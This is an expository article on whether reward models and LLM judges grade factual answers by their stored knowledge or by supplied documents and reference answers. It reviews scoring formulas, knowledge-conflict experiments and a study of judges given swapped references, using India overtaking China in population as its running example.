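# Stored knowledge versus supplied evidence when reward models judge factual claims

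## Reward models, stored knowledge and supplied evidence

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use its output to train the language model or to choose among answers it has already written. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In the best-known version of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the people because they cannot read everything the policy writes during training.

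Reward models score matters of taste, such as tone or length, and matters of fact. Developers build them out of language models, which store facts from their own training, and some of those facts later change. A policy may then give an answer that is correct today but was wrong when the reward model's training data was collected. The reward model may give it a lower score, even with a document in its prompt that supports the answer. The question is whether the stored fact or the document determines the score, and what the policy learns as a result. No published study appears to follow a real changed fact through a reward model's score to a trained policy. Existing experiments each test part of this process, so it matters which part a given result covers.

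### How a reward model produces a score

The most common kind is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes how it usually works. The model joins the prompt and the answer into one text, runs a pre-trained language model over it, and multiplies the vector computed at the last position by a set of learned weights to get the score. Only these weights are added to the pre-trained model, so the reward model starts out with whatever facts the language model learned in pre-training.

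To train the scorer, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to preferences. With x for the prompt, A and B for two answers and r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also contains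 no term for truth. If the people who compared answers in 2021 preferred the one that was correct in 2021, the model learned to score that answer highly.

The second kind is the judge, a language model prompted or trained to give its verdict in words. A judge serves as a reward model when developers use its verdicts in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that instructs the model to compare two answers on six qualities, including accuracy, explain itself briefly and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Besides these instructions, the prompt contains only the user's question and the two answers, so the judge can check accuracy only against its stored knowledge. Developers who need a number can take it from the model's probabilities. *GRAM* (2025), for example, uses the probability that the model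 assigns to the label that marks one answer as better than another, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.

The third kind involves no separate scorer at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual training goal, which is to raise the reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a fixed starting model called the reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

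π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to preference pairs, a method known as DPO, and the finished policy also serves as an implicit reward model. Its reward for an answer is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the finished policy to its probability at the start of preference training.

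An implicit reward reflects what preference training changed, whereas a scalar model or a judge can draw on stored facts directly. Suppose the reference model strongly favours an outdated answer over the current one, and preference training leaves the odds between them unchanged. The two answers then get the same implicit reward, however strongly both models favour the outdated one.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, call the three kinds of reward model discriminative, generative and implicit, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies implicit models as discriminative.

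### Parametric memory and the evidence a model can receive

A model's parametric memory is the set of facts held in its weights, also called parameters, as opposed to text that it can consult. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system that had both, combining a text generator with 400 million parameters and a searchable index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages. To show that changing the index could update the system without further training, they listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, those figures fell to 12% and 4%.

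So the documents largely decided the answers, while the generator's weights stayed the same. This has limited implications for reward models, because Lewis and colleagues had trained their generator to write from retrieved passages, and because it wrote answers rather than scoring them as a reward model does. The system also still used its parametric memory. On one standard set of questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

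The question "Which country has the most people?" has an outdated answer, China, and a current one, India. China was the most populous country for a long time, with 823 million people to India's 558 million in 1970. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country* (Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, 2023), a United Nations policy brief, projected that India would match China's population in April 2023, at 1,425,775,850 people, and then pass it. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (JIRCAS, 2026) puts India at about 1.48 billion and China at 1.41 billion. This example comes from *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which found China still listed as the correct answer in a test set released in 2023.

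*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when a stored fact has gone out of date. A fact has "drifted" if a*(τ) ≠ a*(now), where a*(t) is the true answer at time t and τ is the latest date that the model's training data covers. For example, if a model's data ends in 2022 and the question is which country has the most people, a*(τ) is China and a*(now) is India. The paper also separates two errors that look alike from outside. A model that named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 was recalling something that used to be true, whereas other wrong answers matched nobody who had ever held the post.

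A model's memory is often older than its newest data, though the definition assumes that the two are equally current. The same study found that a model with data up to September 2022 named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. A reward model with data from 2024 could likewise still favour China, because so much of the older text does. Elbadry and colleagues tested existing methods for detecting signs of uncertainty or error on six language models, and these methods identified the facts that had changed about as well as chance. A detector that they trained for the purpose, on the models' internal activations, did much better. All six models were answering questions, so whether reward models behave the same way would need to be tested.

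A developer can give a reward model evidence by putting documents into the prompt, usually the same ones that the policy had when it wrote its answer. Jin and colleagues test reward models in this way. A scalar model takes the question, documents and answer as one text and outputs a single number. A developer can instead supply a reference answer, which a judge is instructed to treat as correct when grading. This may be a single word, such as "India", with no source or date. Some reward models run their own searches, so the evidence depends on the queries they write, which outdated memory can also shape. Very often the model receives no evidence, as in the MT-Bench prompt. When evidence contradicts a model's parametric memory, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

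### The reward margin

To see which side is winning in such a conflict, compare the scores of the two answers. Let q be the question and E the evidence, say a population table from 2026. The reward margin is the score of the current answer minus the score of the outdated one, and it comes in two versions:

margin without evidence = r(q, India) − r(q, China)

margin with evidence = r(q, E, India) − r(q, E, China)

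A positive margin favours India. The two answers should match in everything except the country, or else the margin will also pick up differences in length and style. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "reward margin" for the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, which comes to the same thing if people prefer the current answer.)

Scores under different prompts are not comparable, so it isn't enough to check whether India's score goes up when the table is added. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every preference unchanged, and adding a document changes the prompt. Both scores might rise by 0.4 for reasons unrelated to population, and subtracting one from the other removes that shift.

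The following table uses invented numbers for three imaginary reward models. Without evidence, each model gives India a score of 1.0 and China a score of 3.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this margin of −2.0 corresponds to a 12% chance of preferring India.

| Imaginary reward model | India, with evidence | China, with evidence | Margin with evidence | Chance of preferring India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
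| Ignores the evidence | 1.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Moves, but not far enough | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Follows the evidence | 3.2 | 1.2 | +2.0 | 88% |

A test that records only which answer scored higher would fail both of the first two models, even though the table had no effect on one model's scores and moved the other's three quarters of the way to a tie. This difference does not matter for uses such as best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so it would choose China over India with either model. The difference can affect training methods that use the size of the scores.

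Both margins are necessary because a reward model trained on data from 2026 may favour India without a document, and its positive margin with evidence would then not show whether it used the document. The change from the margin without evidence to the margin with evidence measures the effect of the evidence, and it is 0, 1.5 and 4.0 points for the three models in the table. The same arithmetic works for a judge that reports a probability p of preferring India. Its margin is log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the function σ, so a p of 12% again gives about −2.0.

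### When memory or evidence is wrong

So far the evidence has been correct and the memory outdated. That is one of four combinations:

| | Evidence right: a population table from 2026 | Evidence wrong: an almanac from 2015, or a forged page |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right: India** | Both favour India | Conflict: memory favours India, evidence favours China |
| **Memory wrong: China** | Conflict: evidence favours India, memory favours China | Both favour China |

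When a reward model's stored knowledge and the supplied evidence are both outdated, there is no conflict between them to signal the error. The model scores "China" higher, and the almanac supports that answer.

The two conflicts are harder because in both, a text contradicts a stored fact. A reward model that always followed the text would be right about the 2026 table and wrong about the forgery, and one that always followed its stored knowledge would get the opposite results. To do well on both, a reward model needs further evidence, such as the document's date, its source, or a second document. An experiment containing only one of the conflicts can therefore show whether a reward model favours the text or its stored knowledge, but not whether it has good judgement.

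Whether a reward model is right to favor stored knowledge or supplied evidence depends on how experimenters define the better answer. They define it either as the answer the documents support or as the true one. Jin and colleagues use both standards in a single benchmark. For general helpfulness, the preferred answers are useful, accurate and faithful to the retrieved documents. To test conflicts, they had GPT-4o write documents with false content. The preferred answer there is the true one, so scoring the document's answer higher is a mistake, even though the helpfulness part calls for it.

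When a fact has changed and the supplied evidence is up to date, judging a reward model by agreement with the evidence gives the same result as judging it by truth. India is both the answer in the 2026 table and the true answer, so a reward model that scores China highest fails by either standard. The two standards can give different results only when the answer in the evidence differs from the true one, because the document is false or old. For example, if a reward model is given a forged page that puts Indonesia first and scores Indonesia above India, it passes on agreement but fails on truth.

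This matters for interpreting the experiments because false documents are much easier to obtain than changed facts. A language model can write a forgery, but to use a real change, a researcher has to find one, date it and establish what the reward model learned before it. Resistance to forgeries is ambiguous, though. The reward model may be good at spotting unreliable text, or it may simply give little weight to any document that contradicts what it learned in training. In the second case, it would favor China just as strongly when the 2026 table contradicts that answer.

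Whether an answer is true depends on the date in question. The 2015 almanac was accurate when it came out and is still the right evidence for a question about 2015. Even a dated answer can be uncertain. India's last census before its population passed China's was in 2011, and Hertog and colleagues warn that the date of the crossover is approximate and open to revision. In their figures for July 2023, India is only about 3 million people ahead, at 1,429 million to China's 1,426 million, so a question about early 2023 would be a poor test of any reward model. A question about 2026 would be a better one, because the gap is about 70 million by then.

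## Language models answering from a passage that contradicts what they learned

Researchers first studied knowledge conflicts in question-answering models, and tests of judges borrow methods from that work. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model to answer a question from memory, then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer. The experiments in this section don't include a reward model or a policy in training, so they test only how a language model weighs a passage against its parametric memory.

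### Swapping the answer inside a passage

The standard way to create a conflict is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. It starts with a question, its correct answer and a passage that contains the answer. One of their examples is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", with a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The procedure has four steps:

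1. A program checks that the answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and drops the question if it is not.
2. It picks a replacement of the same type at random from the answers to other questions, such as Taiwan.
3. It changes every "Germany" in the passage to "Taiwan".
4. The model reads the question and the altered passage, and the researchers record whether it answers Germany, Taiwan or something else.

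They summarised the results with the memorization ratio:

M = p_original / (p_original + p_substitute)

Here p_original is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_substitute is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model answers "Germany" 20% of the time and "Taiwan" 50% of the time, M is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The ratio excludes the remaining 30% of answers, which match neither.

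The researchers trained versions of T5, a text generator, to answer questions from retrieved passages. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

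It was sometimes reasonable for the models to give the original answer instead of the one in the passage. When the program replaced a number or date with a name, the passage became nonsense, and the models gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

The design also didn't establish that the model had stored the answers. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, but it could have done that just by reading the passage. In their main setup the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. The low figure could mean that the model trusted the passage, or equally that it had no memory of the answer and so faced no conflict.

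### Why later results disagreed

Replacing a name in a passage can leave other details that point to the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", but the mention of the monument supports that answer, so it probably doesn't show that the model failed to read the passage.

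The researchers therefore built their conflicts differently, first asking each model a question with no passage and having it write out the background for its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a whole new passage supporting a different answer, for instance that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since this suggested that its memory was not firm.

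The same models received both kinds of passage, so differences between models cannot explain the result. When the passage had swapped names, the models mostly answered from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. When they received a single coherent passage, they readily adopted its answer. But when they received one passage supporting each answer, they tended to choose the one that agreed with their memory.

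The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi gave models several passages and varied how many had the answer replaced. On Natural Questions, with a quarter of the passages altered, 67% of answers matched the original and 10% the substitute. With half altered, the original still led, by 46% to 28%. With all of them altered, the figures were 0% and 68%. A tendency to favour remembered answers would produce the lead at the even split, although clumsy substitutions could also account for some of it.

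All these passages were artificial, and most of them were false. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that a model got wrong from memory, and gave it a real document containing the right answer. Across six datasets, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. But Llama2-7B switched to the correct answer 77% of the time on average, and to a different wrong answer 21% of the time.

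In the few failures, the model's wrong answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One model answered "Beyoncé" from memory when asked who had been the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner but mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of failures, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases.

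To test whether mentioning a model's wrong answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, Kortukov and colleagues added that answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of cases in which Llama2-7B repeated its error rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and the share of correct answers fell by 13 percentage points. Mixtral's increases were smaller, between about 3 and 10 points. The researchers call this effect parametric bias. A stricter test would also insert wrong answers that the model had not given, because the model may sometimes answer with any plausible name in the prompt.

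Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. That may be too optimistic for outdated facts. A model's wrong answer to an obscure question, such as which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, may be little more than a guess, which is easy to give up. An answer that a lot of older text supports, such as "China", may be harder to dislodge. Neither Kortukov and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues singled out answers that used to be true. Longpre and colleagues tested correct answers, and Kortukov and colleagues tested answers that were wrong for any reason.

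### Deciding whether a premise supports a statement

A judge with a document has to determine whether the document supports an answer. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a small version of this task in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. A model receives a premise and a statement, and labels whether the premise entails the statement. Facts the model learned in training should make no difference to the label.

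Each model first judged whether the statement was true, false or unknown, with no premise. The relation in the premise was then replaced with a random one between the same names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which supports the statement "George Bush is a politician from Texas", became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. Each model was given four worked examples and chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. "Entailment" should usually be wrong for the new premises. A check by hand found that 86.6% of them did not support their statements, 9.6% still did by accident, and 3.8% were unclear.

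All three models wrongly chose "entailment" about twice as often for statements they had already called true. The table also gives their scores on the original pairs, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | How many times likelier a false "entailment" was for statements the model called true | Score when memory pointed to the correct verdict | Score when memory pointed to the wrong verdict |
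|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 | 79.1 | 31.5 |

The last column includes the case that matters most for a current answer, where the premise supports a statement that the model does not judge to be true. "Apple bought Samsung" supports "Apple owns Samsung", whatever a model has read about the two companies. A reward model with outdated memory faces the same problem when a 2026 population table supports the answer "India". The random premises test for the opposite error, accepting a familiar statement that the premise does not support. A reward model that makes this error could give credit to "China" when the document does not support that answer.

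Two further results suggest that memory is the cause. When McKenna and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "location X" and "food Y", the gap between the last two columns shrank for every model, from 57 to 18 points for LLaMA and from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5. Telling the models to ignore what they had learned changed little. LLaMA and PaLM had received no training beyond pre-training, so the bias can appear without instruction tuning or human feedback. These models are now several generations old, and the sizes of the effects should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

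### What instruction tuning does

Instruction tuning trains a pre-trained model on examples of requests and good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this training makes models follow a supplied text more closely at first, then less closely as it continues. The decline is surprising because many of the training examples include a text to work from. They gave models passages with fictional answers and measured how often the models used those answers. For Llama2-7B, the rate rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia and Mistral models and with three different training sets.

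The researchers then tried to find the cause by removing parts of the training data:

- The models might have been memorising new facts that contradicted the test passages. Removing examples about countries and capitals did not prevent the decline on a test about capitals.
- Too few examples might have included a text. Keeping only the roughly 30% that did include one did not prevent it either.
- The text might often have been unnecessary. Removing the quarter of examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the text almost eliminated the decline.

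Some training examples include a text the model doesn't need, such as an overview of Lionel Messi's career attached to a question about which country he plays for. Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which a model learns. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples it cannot answer without the text, and correcting them teaches it to read the text. Once those errors are small, examples like the Messi question have more influence, and the model can improve on them by using its memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model.

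Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that models became worse at using information in the prompt after instruction tuning, and that few examples in three common training sets depended on such information. Training can instead improve this ability, as *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found for models trained on examples with supporting text.

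The explanation could also apply to reward models. If the documents in preference pairs mostly repeat what a reward model has already learned, it can learn to predict people's choices without using the documents. Goyal and colleagues did not train any reward models, so this is a conjecture.

### Models in 2026

More recent models often follow a passage even when it is wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model wrote a document arguing for a wrong option, and the five models then chose an answer and justified it briefly. The study used new documents on health, economics and psychology, along with two existing test sets. The models usually adopted the document's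 answer in all of these except FaithEval, whose passages contain openly counterfactual claims.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini's rate was closer to those of Qwen and DeepSeek, the two open-weight models. Models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of responses, and they were much more likely to keep their own answer when they did. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see.

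Every conflicting document was false, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5.4 and Claude would also keep an outdated answer when the document is right. A second experiment suggests that they resist selectively. When the models used the documents in realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol, they flagged nearly all the documents they rated as scientifically impossible but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A report that India has overtaken China is entirely plausible, so these models might well accept it.

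Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, kept each question fixed and changed only the facts supplied with it. They tested questions that a model could answer correctly from memory, giving it wrong facts but allowing it to use its own knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% of these questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer in about 20% of cases and declined to answer in most of the rest. A larger system that included having the models write down what they knew before answering raised the shares of correct answers to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

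Their theoretical argument is that no fixed preference for passages or memory can be best everywhere. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 0. Let π be the share of passages that are right. Any method that ignores π has the average score

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) and S(0) are its averages on right and wrong passages. A model that always repeats the passage scores 2π − 1, which is 0.8 if 90% of passages are right and −0.4 if only 30% are. Qwen answering from memory was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%, for a score of about −0.01 whatever the passages say. Following the passage is therefore better when slightly more than half of the passages are right, and worse when most are wrong. The best policy depends on how reliable the documents are, which a model cannot work out from the disagreement alone.

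Entity substitution, which replaces key names in a passage, still lowers small models' accuracy. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 56%. That result is compatible with the others if, as Xie and colleagues found, models are less likely to follow a passage with swapped names than a coherent one.

### From answering to judging

Evidence may be easier for a judge to follow than for an answering model, because the judge compares answers that are already written. An answering model has to find "India" in the population table and write it, while a judge sees both "India" and "China" and only has to check which one the table supports. Sun, Bai and Dredze argue in *Task Matters* (2025) that the effect of a conflict depends on the knowledge a task requires, so rates measured on answering models may not hold for judges.

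Judging also recreates the condition under which models had trouble in Kortukov and colleagues' study. Whenever a policy gives an outdated answer that matches the judge's memory, the judge's prompt contains its own wrong answer, with no instruction to ignore it. A scalar reward model that scores one answer at a time reads "China" when it scores the outdated answer, but not necessarily when it scores the current one, "India". Parametric bias could then raise the outdated answer's score and shrink the reward margin, even if the model reads the table correctly when scoring the current answer.

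An answering model can respond to a conflict between a document and its stored knowledge in ways that a scalar reward model cannot. Llama could decline to answer, and GPT-5.4 could give the document's claim along with a correction. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, which doesn't distinguish a suspected error in the document from a flaw in the answer. A judge that writes out its verdict can mention the conflict, but training usually uses only its final choice or score.

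The answering experiments also record only which answer the model gave, so they miss partial shifts that can show up in the reward margin. To test judges, researchers can adapt entity substitution by swapping the reference answer instead of a name in a passage.

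## Judges given a reference answer they believe is wrong

A reference answer takes less interpreting than a passage, so it should be easier for a judge to follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges do follow it when it contradicts what they learned in training. It appears to be the most direct test of this question so far, but it covers only the judge's verdict, since the researchers did not train a policy on the results. A judge's "belief" here means the answer it gives to a question without a reference.

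### How the test works

Each test item has five parts: a question q, an original reference r_o, a swapped reference r_s, and two candidate answers, c_o and c_s, which agree with r_o and r_s respectively. In one item, the question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the swapped reference is Jens Lehmann, and each candidate answer names one of them. The judge grades both candidates against both references, which makes four pairings:

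| | Candidate names Buffon | Candidate names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference: Buffon** | Should be "correct" | Should be "incorrect" |
| **Reference: Lehmann** | Should be "incorrect" | Should be "correct" |

The study's main measure is the gap between accuracy with original references (the average over the top row) and accuracy with swapped references (the average over the bottom row). The gap would be zero for a judge that only checked whether the names match. It would be 100 points for a judge that ignored the reference and always graded from its stored knowledge of Buffon, because it would get everything right in the top row and everything wrong in the bottom row.

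The researchers adapted entity substitution to change the reference in four ways:

- A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question, such as the name Joyce John II for the goalkeeper.
- A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann.
- A popularity swap uses either a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, or an obscure one, such as Izumi Iimura.
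- A belief swap uses the judge's own answer, on questions where that answer differs from the original reference.

For plausible swaps, the researchers asked all thirteen judges about each new reference and kept only those that no judge accepted as true. One suggestion in the instructions given to GPT-5 was to name someone who had held the same title at a different time. Some of these references may therefore be outdated, while the judge's memory is right.

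About 1,000 questions each came from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions; PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame; and SciQ, a set of science questions. Another 452 came from the August 2025 edition of FreshQA, whose makers update its answers as the world changes. The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which reason at length before they answer. All used the grading instructions OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA benchmark.

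### Accuracy with original and swapped references

The table gives accuracy for nine of the judges with random swaps, in percent.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | NQ-Open, original | NQ-Open, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 96.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 98.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 95.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6 | 56.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
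| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 98.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 98.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 98.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 98.7 | 91.5 |

With swapped references on SciQ, GPT-4o was no more accurate than chance, although the task requires only comparing two short texts. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not fix the problem, which is fair if capacity means the number of parameters. On NQ-Open, the gap was 23.7 points for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-4B, and it was larger for the bigger Qwen-2.5-32B (30.4) and Qwen-3-30B (28.9).

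The paper calls the failure a fundamental limitation of current judges, but as a claim about capability, this fits the figures only for models that give a verdict without reasoning first. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Reasoning cut Qwen-3-30B's loss on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8, though it barely helped the 4B model there. The reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen models are separate releases, so other differences in their training may have contributed.

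Plausible swaps did much less damage than random ones. On FreshQA, eleven of the thirteen judges lost two points or less, while GPT-4o lost 8.4 and GPT-4.1 lost 4.4. Losses on SciQ ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5 to 22.0 for GPT-4o. These figures are a better guide to the effect of outdated facts than the random-swap results, because real changes usually replace one plausible answer with another, as when a country's new president is likely to be a politician.

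### Which verdicts go wrong

The appendix breaks accuracy down by pairing. The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on NQ-Open with random swaps.

| Pairing | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference, original answer | 94.5 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Original reference, swapped answer | 98.5 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| Swapped reference, original answer | 91.7 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 92.6 |
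| Swapped reference, swapped answer | 26.8 | 50.6 | 96.2 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o's main error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference, which it did about 73% of the time. If the reference named Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper, it would usually mark "Joyce John II" wrong. Nine of the thirteen judges made this error more often than the opposite one, failing to reject the original answer. GPT-5, Qwen-2.5-72B and the two reasoning Qwen models made the opposite error more often. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B failed to reject the original answer 76% of the time, though it nearly always accepted the matching one.

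Suppose a judge remembers China as the most populous country, and its reference answer is India. The error GPT-4o tends to make is to reject "India", and the one the small reasoning model tends to make is to accept "China". Both shrink the reward margin. If the reward is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the average margin between the answer that matches the reference and the one that doesn't is

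average margin = P(accepts matching answer) − P(accepts other answer) = 2 × accuracy − 1

This formula leaves out the verdict "not attempted", which the grading instructions also allow. With original references on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy of 98.5% gives an average margin of 0.97. With randomly swapped references, its accuracy of 49.8% gives a margin of almost zero, because it accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the new reference and at most 14.5% of the original answers. The new reference usually stopped GPT-4o from rewarding the answer it remembered, but usually did not lead it to reward the matching answer.

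Replacing the reference with a plausible wrong answer, rather than a random one, changed which error Llama-3.1-8B made more often. On NQ-Open, it accepted 99.5% of the answers that matched a plausible new reference, compared with 57.4% for a random one, but it correctly rejected the original answer only 55.6% of the time. Much of its failure to reject the original answer comes from leniency rather than reliance on stored knowledge, since it correctly rejected the plausible wrong answer only 63.9% of the time when the prompt contained the original reference. GPT-4o still mostly erred by rejecting matching answers, and accepted 71.2% of them.

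### How firmly a judge holds its belief

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' stored knowledge. Their main evidence is the belief swap, in which the gap on NQ-Open fell to almost zero when the new reference was the judge's own answer. Changing a reference therefore does not cause the gap by itself, and the judges had no general difficulty with the grading instructions. The control also makes a general bias towards longer answers an unlikely explanation. The prompts for writing candidates asked for a short paragraph supporting the original answer but only one sentence for the swapped one, so such a bias would have produced a gap here too.

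The same control also implies that judges do not simply side with their memory, though the paper does not discuss this. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's belief, so judges who simply sided with their memory would have graded clearly worse with the original references than with their own answers as references. Instead, they graded about as accurately with references they disagreed with as with references they agreed with.

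GPT-4o's other figures support this reading. Its own answer differed from the original reference on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, yet it rejected the answer matching that reference on only about 55. Even if all 55 were among those 327, GPT-4o accepted an answer it would not have given on at least 272 of them, or 83%. The same calculation for FreshQA, using its plausible-swap figures, gives at least 186 out of 200, or 93%. The FreshQA answers were current in August 2025, a year after the date of the GPT-4o version tested, so some of these 200 disagreements probably concern facts that had changed since its training. These disagreements are the study's closest test of a judge with outdated knowledge and a current reference, and GPT-4o nearly always followed the reference.

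Many of the disagreements were probably mild, though. When asked for a word for the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the reference was "separationism". GPT-5 disagreed with 351 of the NQ-Open references, which suggests that many of those questions are ambiguous or have poor or outdated answers. Where a judge was wrong, it may only have been guessing, as Kortukov and colleagues' answering models may have been. These results don't show what happens when a judge firmly believes an answer that used to be true.

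Two further analyses suggest that it matters how firmly the judge holds its belief. For questions about people, one compared swaps to one of the 50 most-viewed people in PopQA with swaps to one of the 50 least-viewed. The gap was much larger for famous names with every judge. In one item, the actor who played the Elephant Man changed from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson, and a model has been trained on enough text about Johnson to judge that unlikely. It has little basis for ruling out a name that rarely appeared in its training data. Both sets of swaps used the same questions, so the judge's knowledge of the original answer was the same and only its knowledge of the replacement differed.

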